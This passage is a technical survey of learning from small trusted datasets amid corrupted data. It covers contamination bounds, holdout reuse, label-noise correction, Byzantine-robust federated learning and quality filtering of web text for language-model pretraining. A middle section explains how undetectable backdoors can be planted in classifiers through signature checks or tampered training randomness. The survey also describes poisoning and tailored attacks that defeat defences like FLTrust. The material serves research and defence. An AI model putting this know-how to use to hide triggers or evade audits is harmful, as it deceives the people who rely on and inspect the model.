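The guarantees so far assume that every trusted example is a fair draw from p\*, that the learner uses the trusted set only once, and that at least a share α of the pool is honest. But experts make mistakes, and people who agree to be checked may differ from those who refuse. Only some of these failures leave a visible sign.

### Bad examples in the trusted set

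Suppose each trusted example is bad with probability η, and the bad ones can be anything. The learner then samples from a distribution p′ within η of p\* in total variation. Let r again be the distance from p\* to the best candidate.

1. The best candidate is within r + η of p′.
2. A factor-3 method therefore returns a candidate within 3(r + η) + ε of p′.
3. Going from p′ back to p\* adds at most η.

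The chosen candidate is therefore within 3r + 4η + ε of p\*. With r = ε = 0.05, a trusted set with 2% bad examples raises the bound from 0.20 to 0.28.

This argument works for any factor-3 method, but the original proof gives a better bound for the minimum distance estimate. Bad examples add at most η to the error in each trusted share, and that error enters the bound twice, so the bound is 3r + 2η + ε, or 0.24 here. This bound holds even if an adversary inspects the trusted set and replaces a fraction η of it, provided the list was fixed beforehand.

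That condition can fail if the learner splits one corrupted dataset into a part for building the list and a part for choosing from it. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016) points out that the two parts may not be independent, even after a random split. The paper addresses this by restricting the candidates to a fixed, finite set and letting the number of test examples grow with the logarithm of that set's size.

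Methods that use one or two trusted examples have no such protection. Two were enough to choose among twenty means in the earlier example, but at η = 0.02 there is a 4% chance that at least one is bad. A single bad example can move the average anywhere, so the error is then limited only by the spread of the list. Averaging more examples makes this worse, because a set of 35 contains a bad one about half the time. A majority vote is much safer. The vote that needed 26 examples when all were clean needs only 43 at η = 0.1.

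One wrong label from the expert would also ruin Zeng and Shen's crowdsourcing method, because the method would then exclude the 99% of honest workers who answered correctly. An expert who errs on 2% of examples has a 55% chance of getting at least one of the roughly 40 labels in the earlier example wrong.

Wrong labels are common in benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions with known answers used to compare AI models. Some image benchmarks keep only pictures that earlier models got wrong, so they also collect mislabeled pictures. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) rescored 103 models on such pictures. Accepting corrected labels as well as the original ones raised the best model's accuracy from 62.5% to 70.5%. The ranking changed less, and on one benchmark the old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean identical. Errors that affect all candidates about equally do little harm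 to the choice between them, but an adversary would place errors where they favour one candidate.

*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traced many wrong labels in language-model benchmarks to the rules used to build them. Others came from older datasets, whose mistakes sometimes reappear in many generated variants. These errors occur in groups, so treating them as independent can make a trusted set look safer than it is.

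The most direct way to find contamination is to have a second expert recheck random trusted examples. If 149 in a row are correct, the learner can be 95% confident that the contaminated fraction η is below 2%.

### A trusted set from the wrong population

Suppose the target population is 80% urban families and 20% rural ones, and two rules predict whether a child went to hospital.

| | Accuracy, urban | Accuracy, rural | Accuracy, everyone |
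|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 95% | 60% | 88% |
| Rule 2 | 90% | 90% | 90% |

If only urban families agreed to be checked, the trusted set favours Rule 1. That rule is right for urban families, but the goal was to find a rule for all families. Adding more trusted examples from urban families only makes the learner more likely to choose Rule 1.

When the candidates are distributions, the contamination bound also covers trusted data drawn from the wrong distribution, with η as the distance between that distribution and p\*. If the trusted data leaves out a fifth of the population, η can be as large as 0.2. The 4η term is then 0.8, so the bound guarantees almost nothing.

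Truthful pool answers from rural families also count as false now, like the non-students' ratings in the example from Meister and Valiant.

Choosing a rule with a representative trusted set can still serve a small group badly. If only 5% of families were rural, Rule 1 would be right for about 93% of all families and would have the best average accuracy, despite being wrong for 40% of rural families. *Change is Hard* (2023) cites drops of over 20% in accuracy on the worst-served group when researchers chose models by average accuracy. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) found that choosing models this way hurt every method it compared.

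To avoid this, the learner has to know which group each trusted example belongs to and score the groups separately. It then needs about 1,060 trusted examples from each group, the same number that was enough to certify one rule earlier. For a group that is 5% of the population, that means about 21,000 trusted examples drawn at random, or 1,060 drawn directly from the group.

Researchers sometimes use an unrepresentative trusted set on purpose. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) trains a model to tell waterbirds from landbirds when the background is misleading. In its standard setting, the reference set contains only waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. Such a set consists of cases the learner wants the model to get right, rather than the most common cases. *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning* (2018)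 argues that correcting a biased training set is an ill-defined problem without an unbiased test set.

High accuracy on the trusted set doesn't rule out a mismatch, since Rule 1 scores 95% on the urban families. A missing group is a better sign of one. If 20% of the population is rural, a random sample of twenty families has only a 1.2% chance of including no rural families. The learner can notice this only if it records where families live and knows the true rural share.

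### Differences that no trusted example shows

Suppose two candidates behave identically except on a share β of the target distribution. The probability that k trusted examples all miss that share is (1 − β)^k, which is at most e^(−βk). Reducing it to δ takes about

k = ln(1/δ)/β

examples. For β = one in a million and δ = 0.05, that is 3 million. The 3,823 examples that were enough to choose among a million distributions would include a revealing one only 0.4% of the time.

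If two candidate distributions differ only on rare cases with total probability β, they are at most β apart in total variation, so the selection guarantees allow the wrong one to be chosen. But the rare cases may be the ones that matter most, such as patients with a dangerous reaction to a drug. Errors in the trusted set make the difference harder to detect. If 1% of trusted labels are wrong and the candidates differ on one example in a million, there are about 10,000 wrong labels for every example that separates the candidates.

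If the candidates are prediction rules, the learner can run both on the untrusted pool and send an expert only the inputs on which they disagree. This helps only if the pool contains such inputs.

If the candidates differ only on inputs that never occur under p\*, no number of trusted examples is enough to tell them apart. An attacker can create such a difference deliberately with a *backdoor*, which makes the model behave normally unless an input contains a trigger the attacker chose.

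In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a bank that pays an outside company to train its loan classifier. The company can add a routine that checks whether part of each application is a valid *digital signature*, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. If the signature is valid, the routine changes the decision. The company could then guarantee approval to customers who pay for a small change to their applications, for instance in the last digits of the loan amount.

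The paper proves that without the key, no efficient procedure can find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. The proof assumes only that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, as most cryptography does. Both classifiers would therefore have the same accuracy on the bank's held-out examples.

Someone who reads the classifier's code might still notice the signature check. A second construction, for a simple type of network with one hidden layer, hides the backdoor even from someone who can inspect the whole network. The attacker trains on the prescribed data with the prescribed algorithm and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve, no efficient test can distinguish the resulting network from one trained without tampering, even with access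 to all the weights and training data.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, note a weakness in that construction: people without the key can efficiently find input changes at least as powerful as those the backdoor provides. They prove a stronger result for deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, under some conditions on the inputs and later layers. If the matrix compresses the input 10,000-fold, the honest and backdoored networks are only about 0.01 apart in total variation, ignoring logarithmic factors, so no test can reliably tell them apart, however much computing power it uses. The backdoor's owner can change any input substantially while barely changing the output.

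These proofs show that undetectable backdoors exist in particular kinds of model, not that every backdoor is undetectable. They also assume an attacker who controls the training. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) studies attackers whose trigger rule enters the model only through the labels of poisoned training examples. A defender can recover the rule by rerunning the attacker's training procedure if they can inspect the model and have as many labelled examples, with and without the trigger, as the attacker used. But a trusted set drawn from p\* contains no triggered examples, so the defender has to get them elsewhere, for example from deliberate attack tests or an investigation after an incident.

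Users can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) query the model at random inputs that each look ordinary and so rarely contain the trigger, then use the outputs to calculate the answer for a suspicious input. This works only if the true labels have a suitable structure, such as being close to a linear or polynomial function of the input. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) shows that if a strong form of program scrambling is possible, no efficient defence works for all programs of moderate size, even when the trigger is random.

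### Using the same trusted set repeatedly

After choosing a candidate, a learner often builds a new list around it and chooses again using the same trusted examples. The new list depends on those examples, so the earlier proofs no longer apply.

In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrate the danger with pure noise. They generated 10,000 training and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random variables and a random label. They kept 500 variables that were correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined them into a classifier. Its true accuracy was 50%, but its accuracy on the holdout set was above 63%.

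The selection keeps only variables whose chance correlation with the label on the holdout is at least 0.01, and their average correlation is about 0.015. Over 500 variables, these correlations add up to 7.6, while the classifier's total score has a standard deviation of √500, or 22.4. The total score is therefore shifted 0.34 standard deviations toward the correct label, so it has the right sign 63% of the time.

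Reusing the trusted set requires fewer trusted examples if the learner sees only which candidate won. Suppose it chooses among 20 prediction rules in each of ten rounds, and each new list depends only on the previous winners. At most about 10¹³ different rules could ever appear, so the union bound can cover them all. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, ten rounds on the same set need about 7,100 trusted examples, compared with 1,659 for one round and a total of 21,200 for ten rounds with a fresh set each time.

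Dwork and colleagues' *reusable holdout* allows many more rounds by limiting what each answer reveals. The analyst asks for the average of some quantity, such as a rule's error rate, and an algorithm called Thresholdout computes it on both the training set and the holdout. If the two averages differ by less than a threshold with random noise added, it returns the training average, so the analyst learns only that the two are close. Otherwise it returns the holdout average plus noise. After it has given a fixed number of these holdout answers, it stops answering. In the noise experiment, Thresholdout prevented the false result.

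For 1,000 questions, an error of at most 0.1 and 95% confidence, the proof requires about 1.7 million holdout examples, even with a budget of one. With that budget, the guarantee ends at the first question on which the training average is off by more than 0.05. Using a fresh set for every question would take only 530,000 examples in all. For a million questions, the reusable holdout needs 2.8 million examples, compared with 875 million for fresh sets. The experiment used much looser settings than the proof requires.

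The number of times the training data may mislead the analyst is also limited to roughly the square of the holdout's size. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (2014) gives evidence that such limits are unavoidable. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can accurately answer n³ questions from n high-dimensional examples if each question may depend on earlier answers.

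Ordinary reuse of a test set often does little harm. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models and repeatedly chose the best of 30 settings, using either separate validation data or the test set. Choosing on the test set inflated the scores, but in 20 of the 24 main comparisons the average inflation was smaller than the variation between repeated runs. The models' rankings barely changed.

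Deliberate reuse is more dangerous. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) attacked four language-model benchmarks with up to 32,768 submissions each. A false winner was a submission that came first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones. The attack produced one in 95% of trials on average when the leaderboard revealed each submission's task-by-task results unless an earlier submission had matched or beaten it on every task. The rate was 49% when the leaderboard revealed only new overall records.

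The clearest sign of overfitting is that a candidate scores better on the reused set than on fresh trusted examples, so it is worth keeping some trusted examples unused until the end.

### When α is overestimated

Suppose a pool contains four false clouds, each with 23.75% of the points, and an honest cloud with 5%. If the learner assumes that α is 0.2, it looks for clouds that could hold a fifth of the pool, so its list may contain only the four false centres. The learner then uses the trusted examples to pick the false centre closest to the truth, and r may be very large even though this selection works correctly.

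The same error can also make Zeng and Shen's method fail. With α set to 0.2, it accepts any label that about 95% or more of workers agree on. If only 4% of workers are actually honest, the other 96% can agree on a wrong label, and the learner accepts it without asking the expert.

A learner can test a chosen mean w, although it generally can't certify a chosen distribution. For two fresh trusted examples x and y, the expected value of ⟨x − w, y − w⟩ is the squared distance from w to the true mean. In a million dimensions with variance 1, this inner product has a standard deviation of about 1,000. If w is 100 units from the true mean, the expected value is 10,000, which is clearly distinguishable from noise. If w is within the promised 15 units, the expected value is at most 225. The test can therefore detect a very bad list, but it can't distinguish an error of 15 from one of 25.

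Trusted examples can also show that the assumed α is too high. If an event has probability P under p\* and occurs in a fraction Q of the pool, α can't exceed Q/P. In the caregivers' survey, 73.1% of valid records but only 57.2% of all records reported no hospital visit, so α was at most 78%, and its true value was about 47%. This calculation can't give a lower limit on α, because false examples can look just like valid ones.

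Dmitriev, Buhai and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Mixture Learning when Outliers Overwhelm Small Groups*, explain that α can't be estimated from the pool for the same reason. Their algorithm needs only a lower bound on α. It runs a list method with many possible values of α, from that bound upward, and discards candidates with less than the assumed share of the pool nearby. For Gaussian data, the error then depends on the true α rather than on the bound. If the true α is below the bound, the list is still short, but it may not contain a good candidate.

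It is therefore safer to guess α too low than too high. Reducing the assumed α from 0.1 to 0.01 lengthens a list of 2/α candidates from 20 to 200, but this raises the number of trusted examples needed by only about 30% at δ = 0.01. The amount of untrusted data needed grows more, since a method that needs on the order of d/α untrusted examples now needs ten times as many.

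## How are small clean sets used to train models on mostly corrupted data?

The general algorithm of Charikar and colleagues requires convex losses, which neural networks don't have. Practical methods mostly skip the list of candidates and use the clean examples during training to decide how much each data source, label or contributor should count. The best-known methods date from 2018 to 2020, and researchers still test the ones for training across many devices and propose alternatives to them.

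### Weighting whole sources

Training data often come from separate sources, such as laboratories, websites or crowd workers. Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, weight each source by how closely it resembles a small reference set, which serves as the trusted set. They measure the difference by the *discrepancy*

D_i = max over rules h of |loss of h on source i − loss of h on the reference set|.

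The maximum covers only the rules the learner might choose, such as all linear rules. The discrepancy is therefore easier to estimate from a small sample than total variation distance, which covers every possible event.

For yes-or-no labels, the learner can estimate D_i by training a classifier. The learner flips all the labels in source i, adds the reference set with its labels unchanged, and looks for the rule whose error rates on the two sets have the lowest sum. D_i is 1 minus that sum. If the source resembles the reference set, a rule that fits the reference set will get the flipped labels wrong, so the sum is near 1 and D_i is near 0.

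The learner then chooses weights w_i, which are at least zero and add up to 1, to minimise

Σ w_i·D_i + λ·√(Σ w_i²/n_i),

where n_i is the number of examples in source i. The first term favours sources that resemble the reference set, and the second favours spreading the weight over more data. Suppose the reference set and nine other sources have 500 examples each. Using the reference set alone makes the second term 0.045λ, while equal weights on all ten make it 0.014λ. Equal weights are therefore better only if the nine sources have an average discrepancy below 0.034λ. The learner sets λ by cross-validation on the reference set, then trains on the weighted data.

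In their largest experiment, Konstantinov and Lampert split animal photographs into 60 groups of 500. They used one group as the reference set and corrupted some of the other 59, for example by shuffling labels or blurring images. The task was to predict one of 85 attributes, such as whether the animal is black. With 50 groups corrupted, about 83% of the training images came from corrupted groups. Across 510 combinations of attribute and corruption type, weighting the groups was clearly better than using the reference set alone in 442 and clearly better than merging all the data in 468. It was never clearly worse than either. With all 59 groups corrupted, weighting did about as well as using the reference set alone. However, none of these corruptions was designed to make the weighting fail.

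The gains were smaller when the sources differed naturally. Given 100 trusted reviews of one Amazon product and 100 reviews of each of 956 others, a classifier trained with weighting got the sentiment wrong in 28.9% of reviews, compared with 30.1% when trained on the trusted reviews alone and 31.2% when trained on all reviews merged.

Grouping can help even without a trusted set. Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*, assume that more than half of N sources are honest and that an adversary can rewrite the rest. Their learner keeps every source that has a low discrepancy from at least half of the others, then trains on the merged remainder. A source that passes must resemble at least one honest source, so it can do little harm. If a share α of the sources is honest and each has s examples, the excess error is of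 order

1/√(αNs) + (1 − α)/√s,

apart from logarithmic factors, when the adversary controls a fixed set of sources. This falls to zero as s grows. A learner that merges the sources first has no such guarantee. With α = 0.6, an adversary can give it an error above 8% with probability at least 1/20, however large the sources are. Adding more sources of the same size doesn't remove the adversary's influence either, because some error of order (1 − α)/s remains.

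When most sources are corrupted, the corrupted ones can agree with each other, so the learner again needs trusted examples. If one honest source is large enough to train a good rule, the learner can train a rule on each source and choose the one with the lowest error on held-out trusted examples. With 59 sources, the learner needs about 1,900 trusted examples, by the earlier formula, to get an error within 10 percentage points of the best rule's.

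### Estimating how the labels were changed

Sometimes the examples are genuine and only their labels are wrong. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018), in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, use clean examples to estimate a table C, where C_ij is the probability that an example of class i carries the label j. Their method, *Gold Loss Correction*, has four steps:

1. Train a classifier on the untrusted data, so that it learns to predict the corrupted labels.
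2. Run it on the trusted examples of each class i and average its predicted probabilities. The averages form row i of C.
3. Train a new classifier. On untrusted examples, convert its predictions into predictions of the corrupted label by means of C before calculating the loss. On trusted examples, use its predictions directly.
4. Use the new classifier without the conversion on future data.

Suppose 70% of cat pictures are labelled "dog". If the new classifier is certain that a picture shows a cat, the conversion changes its prediction to 30% "cat" and 70% "dog". This matches how cat pictures are labelled, so the wrong labels no longer push the classifier towards "dog". Even if every cat is labelled "dog" and every dog "cat", the labels remain fully informative once a few clean examples reveal the swap.

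The estimate assumes that the corruption depends on the true class and not on the particular picture. An adversary who mislabels only black cats would violate this assumption. Training directly on the trusted examples gives some protection.

Hendrycks and his co-authors tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. They corrupted between 0% and 100% of the untrusted labels and averaged the error over that range. The table shows the results with 2,500 trusted images. The last column gives the results for the method from *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, which weights individual examples.

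| Corruption | Trusted images only | All images, no correction | Gold Loss Correction | Example weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 39.6% | 31.9% | 9.0% | 30.5% |
| Each class flipped to one other | 39.6% | 53.3% | 6.6% | 21.9% |

The advantage was much smaller when the wrong labels came from a weak classifier that was right on 40% of images. With 500 trusted images, the correction reduced the error from 28.3% to 26.9%.

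### Weighting examples by their gradients

Example weighting needs no model of how the labels went wrong. At each training step, the learner computes the gradient g_i of the loss on each example in a small batch, and the average gradient g_c on clean examples. The weight of example i is

w_i = max(0, ⟨g_i, g_c⟩) / Σ_j max(0, ⟨g_j, g_c⟩),

or zero if every inner product is negative or zero. The learner then updates the model with the weighted gradients. An example counts only if learning from it would also reduce the loss on the clean set.

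Suppose a logistic regression predicts hospital visits from two survey answers, and its parameters are still zero. Each record's gradient is then −yx/2, as in the earlier classification example. We have one clean record and a batch of two untrusted records.

| Record | Answers x | Label y | Gradient | Inner product with clean gradient | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (2, 0) | +1 | (−1, 0) | | |
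| A | (2, 2) | +1 | (−1, −1) | 1 | 1 |
| B | (2, −2) | −1 | (1, −1) | −1 | 0 |

With equal weights, the average gradient of A and B is (0, −1). A step of size 0.5 changes the parameters to (0, 0.5) and leaves the loss on the clean record at 0.69. With the weights in the table, the same step gives (0.5, 0.5) and reduces that loss to 0.31. If B had the label +1, its inner product would also be 1, and each record would get half the weight. The method gives B zero weight whether B's label is wrong or the clean record is unrepresentative.

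In the original experiments, gradient weighting made training take about three times as long as usual. With 40% of CIFAR-10 labels randomised and 1,000 clean images, it reached 86.9% accuracy. Ordinary training reached 68.0%, ordinary training followed by extra training on the clean images reached 78.7%, and training on the clean images alone reached 46.6%. Random example weights followed by the same extra training reached 86.6%, so gradient weighting contributed little to the gain in this test.

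The clean gradients mattered more when the corruption moved 40% of images into a single class. With ten clean images per class, gradient weighting reached 86.7% accuracy, compared with 69.5% for random weights. But ordinary training that was stopped early and then finished on the clean images reached 85.2%. Reducing the clean set to 15 images in total lowered the accuracy of gradient weighting by about 2 percentage points, and using more than 100 did not improve it further.

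These tests corrupted at most half of the labels. Hendrycks and his co-authors tried a wider range of corruption rates, and gradient weighting did far worse than label correction, probably because it can only ignore wrong labels, while label correction can learn from them. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, gradient weighting did worse on average than no correction.

### Scoring updates from many devices

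In *federated learning*, phones, hospitals or other *clients* train a shared model without handing over their data. In each round, a server sends out the current model. Each client trains it on its own data and returns an *update*, the resulting change in the model's parameters. The server then applies the average update. A single malicious client can ruin that average by sending an enormous update. Defences that remove outliers generally fail once malicious clients are the majority.

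Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, give the server a small clean dataset of its own. In each round:

1. The server trains the current model on its clean data and obtains an update g₀.
2. It gives each client update g_i the score max(0, cos(g_i, g₀)), where the cosine is 1 for updates in the same direction and −1 for opposite ones.
3. It rescales every client update to the length of g₀.
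4. It applies the average of the rescaled updates, weighted by their scores.

The scores are similar to those in gradient weighting, but the rescaling prevents a client from gaining influence by sending a longer update.

A model trained only on the server's 100 clean images of handwritten digits had an error of 21%. FLTrust reduced this to 5% or 6% when a fifth of the clients were malicious. Under existing attacks, it still worked with up to 90% malicious clients. Under an attack designed specifically for FLTrust, its error stayed close to that of training without an attack with about 40% to 60% malicious clients, depending on the dataset. Increasing the clean set from 100 to 500 images helped only slightly.

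A biased clean set did much more damage. Cao and his co-authors drew a growing share of the 100 clean images from one of the ten classes. In the runs with attacks, a fifth of the clients were malicious.

| Share of clean set in one class | Digits, no attack | Digits, tailored attack | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, tailored attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (balanced) | 5% | 6% | 18% | 20% |
| 40% | 6% | 8% | 18% | 27% |
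| 60% | 8% | 13% | 21% | 68% |
| 80% | 11% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

A 90% error rate is no better than guessing. A moderate bias did little harm without an attack, so it could go unnoticed until malicious clients exploited it.

A recent retest was less favourable to FLTrust. Shestakov, Aletov and Beznosikov (2026), in *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization*, trained a larger network on CIFAR-10 with ten clients. They compared FLTrust with newer methods, including their own Grad-BANT, which scores an update by

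⟨g_i, g₀⟩ − (Lγ/2)·‖g_i‖².

Here g_i and g₀ are gradients, γ is the step size and L is an upper bound on the curvature of the clean loss. The score times γ is a lower bound on how much a step along g_i reduces the clean loss. Clients also compress their updates with random projections that roughly preserve inner products, which halved the data they sent in this test.

| Attack and share of malicious clients | FLTrust accuracy | Grad-BANT | TS-minimum-grad |
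|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 91.0% | 92.2% |
| Flipped labels, 60% | 70.4% | 86.2% | 88.7% |
| Random updates, 40% | 10.0% | 62.0% | 90.1% |
| Small shifts of the honest average, 60% | 10.0% | 53.9% | 88.2% |
| Reversed honest average, 70% | 10.1% | 82.7% | 67.7% |

FLTrust's collapse under random updates is puzzling. In a network with about 11 million parameters, a random update has a cosine similarity of roughly 0.0003 with the server's update, so it should get almost no weight. The training settings may partly explain the collapse. The newer methods were better in every row, though neither was best against all attacks.

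All these methods struggle when clients have different kinds of data. *FL-OA* (2026) points out that honest updates then differ from the server's, which makes malicious ones harder to detect. When Shestakov and colleagues gave clients very uneven mixtures of classes, Grad-BANT's accuracy under flipped labels fell from 86.2% to 74.2%. *FoggyTrust* (Rassou, 2026) scores updates separately within groups of similar clients and reports an improvement of more than 50% over FLTrust on CIFAR-10 under two attacks. *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) pulls each update towards the clean direction, with a stronger pull on updates that point further away, so that unusual but honest clients can still contribute.

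A server also needs a source of clean data. Google had employees type on its phone keyboard to create a clean set for next-word prediction, although employees may not type like other users. In *Federated Art Chase* (2026), the provider trains an initial model on clean data before involving any clients, so it can easily keep 1,000 of those images for FLTrust.

### What the proofs cover

Several of these methods have theorems that hold however much of the data is corrupted, but the theorems promise less than the experiments suggest.

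| Method | Most corruption tested | Proof that covers a corrupted majority |
|---|---|---|
| Source weighting | All 59 untrusted sources | Bound on the error for new examples |
| Gold Loss Correction | 100% of untrusted labels | None |
| Gradient weighting | 100% of untrusted labels | Convergence on the clean set only |
| FLTrust | 95% of clients | Bound on the distance from the best model, for strongly convex losses |
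| Grad-BANT | 70% of clients | Convergence up to a remaining error, without convexity |

For source weighting, the excess error is at most 2·Σ w_i·D_i plus two terms for sampling error and the flexibility of the rules. The bound uses the true discrepancies and treats the weights as fixed, but the algorithm estimates both from the data. Konstantinov and colleagues note that the bound assumes a weaker adversary, who can choose a source's distribution but can't alter individual examples after seeing them.

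Under the theorem for gradient weighting, the loss on the clean set never rises if each training step is small enough and uses the whole clean set. Training then approaches a point where small changes no longer reduce that loss. This doesn't imply a low error on new examples. One experiment used the same 100 clean images for 80,000 steps, so the model could have fitted them closely and still done poorly on other images.

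FLTrust's theorem allows any number of malicious clients, but it requires a strongly convex loss, which rules out neural networks. It also assumes the clean set and the honest clients' data come from the same distribution. After many rounds, the model's distance from the best one is at most of order √(d/k), where d is the number of parameters and k is the size of the clean set. Training on the k clean examples alone already gives an error of that order, so the theorem doesn't show that the clients help.

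The same is true of Grad-BANT. Suppose the squared difference between the clean gradient and the honest clients' average gradient g is at most η₀ + η₁‖g‖². Without compression, the theorem bounds the squared gradient after unlimited rounds by 2η₀/(1 − η₁) plus a term for differences between clients. Training on the clean set until its gradient is zero would guarantee a bound of η₀/(1 − η₁), half the first term. The number of rounds Grad-BANT needs also grows as 1/α, where α is the share of clients that are honest.

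These federated theorems limit the harm that corrupted data can do. The evidence that untrusted data improve a neural network comes from experiments, such as the drop in error from 21% to about 5% on handwritten digits. The source-weighting bound does allow a provable gain, because sampling error shrinks as the learner adds sources with low discrepancy, but the learner has to know which sources those are.

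## How do curated corpora filter web text for language models?

Developers train language models on trillions of *tokens* (words or pieces of words), mostly from web pages. Much of this text is advertising, boilerplate or gibberish, and there is too much text to check by hand. Developers therefore use a small body of trusted text, such as encyclopedia articles or well-written answers, to decide which pages to keep. They usually do this with a *quality classifier*, a model that learns to tell the trusted text from ordinary web text.

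### How a quality classifier works

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, describe the standard procedure:

1. Choose a reference corpus.
2. Train a classifier on equal numbers of reference documents and random web pages. In their version, a small language model turns each document into 384 numbers, and logistic regression uses these to estimate the probability that the document came from the reference corpus.
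3. Score every web page with that probability.
4. Keep the pages with the highest scores, for example the top 10%.

Nobody tells the classifier which pages are good. It learns only which source each training document came from. Let p_ref(x) and p_web(x) be the probabilities of drawing document x from the reference corpus and from the web. A random training example is x from the reference corpus with probability ½p_ref(x), and x from the web with probability ½p_web(x). The ideal score is therefore

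s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x)).

The score equals r/(r + 1), where r is the ratio p_ref(x)/p_web(x). The score rises with r, so the filter keeps pages that are common in the reference corpus relative to the web. Training on c web pages for every reference document would change the score to r/(r + c), but the ranking would stay the same.

Suppose there are only three kinds of page:

| Kind of page | Share of reference | Share of web | Ratio r | Score |
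|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | 30% | 2% | 15 | 0.94 |
| News and blogs | 65% | 38% | 1.7 | 0.63 |
| Adverts | 5% | 60% | 0.08 | 0.08 |

News and blogs make up most of the reference corpus, but explanations score higher because they are so rare on the web. As the filter becomes stricter, the kept text first becomes more like the reference corpus and then less like it:

| Share of web kept | Explanations | News and blogs | Adverts | Total variation distance from reference |
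|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2% | 38% | 60% | 0.55 |
| 40% | 5% | 95% | 0% | 0.30 |
| 10% | 20% | 80% | 0% | 0.15 |
| 2% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.70 |

A real classifier only approximates the ideal score, but it can separate the two sources well. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) rebuilt an early filter using 240 million words from each source, and the classifier correctly identified the source of 91.7% of the held-out text. This shows that the pages it rejects differ from the reference corpus, not that they are bad.

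### The choice of reference corpus

OpenAI used a filter of this kind for GPT-3 (*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, 2020). The web text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The reference corpus combined Wikipedia, books and WebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. OpenAI kept each page with probability (2 − s)⁻⁹, where s is the page's score, rather than using a fixed cutoff. A page with a score of 0.9 had a 42% chance of being kept, and a page with a score of zero had about a 1 in 500 chance. This let in some pages unlike anything in the reference corpus.

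*The Pile* (2021), an open dataset, used the same rule with a reference corpus modelled on WebText alone. Its developers changed the exponent from −9 to −3, which kept 24% of pages instead of 6%. They chose −3 to get the amount of text they wanted, not because a test had shown it to be best.

Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, compared reference corpora directly. They trained a simple classifier on about 400,000 documents, using single words and pairs of neighbouring words as features, and then trained 7-billion-parameter language models on the pages it selected. The scores below are averages over 22 tests, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect.

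| Reference corpus | Share kept | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions with answers, plus Reddit explanations | 10% | 41.0 |
| Same | 15% | 39.8 |
| Same | 20% | 38.7 |
| Wikipedia, books and Reddit-linked pages, as for GPT-3 | 10% | 37.5 |
| Wikipedia | 10% | 35.7 |
| Reddit-linked pages | 10% | 34.7 |

The best-performing reference corpus combined popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms with OpenHermes 2.5, a set of instructions with answers. This corpus is less prestigious than Wikipedia but closer to the tasks in the tests. Nait Saada and colleagues later found that no single reference corpus was best on every test, although this one was a good general choice.

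### Labels written by a language model

Many developers now replace the reference corpus with a written description of good text. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) introduced FineWeb-Edu, for which a large language model rated sample pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. Rating every page with the large model would cost too much, so a much smaller model learned to predict the ratings and scored the rest. The large model's ratings then serve as the trusted data, although they can be wrong.

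Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested how much such ratings depend on style. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in Wikipedia's style without changing the information. The average score from the FineWeb-Edu classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49. Across three classifiers, between 5% and just over 7% of the pages rose from a score of 2 or less to at least 3, the usual cutoff. The labels were part of the problem. On 100 pages chosen mainly because rewriting had changed their scores a lot, human raters gave scores 0.77 points lower on average than the language model did.

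Developers still use both approaches. According to *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026), fast word-based classifiers remain the most common choice, and some datasets combine several of them. *CuraWeb* (2026) scores pages for writing, coherence, completeness and safety, and drops any page that falls below the threshold on any of them. This reduced its collection from 34.2 billion documents to 23.2 billion.

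The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the company Reflection, describes current practice in unusual detail. Reflection wrote instructions for a language-model judge and adjusted them until the judge agreed well with hand-labelled examples. The judge then labelled several hundred thousand pages, and Reflection trained a small classifier on those labels. On a small set of hand-picked difficult pages, this classifier ranked a random good page above a random bad one 91% of the time, compared with 65% for the classifier from *DataComp-LM* and 52% for FineWeb-Edu's, which is little better than chance. Reflection also trained language models on the pages each classifier ranked highly. With the *DataComp-LM* classifier, training would have needed about 35% more computing power to reach the same loss on web text as with Reflection's.

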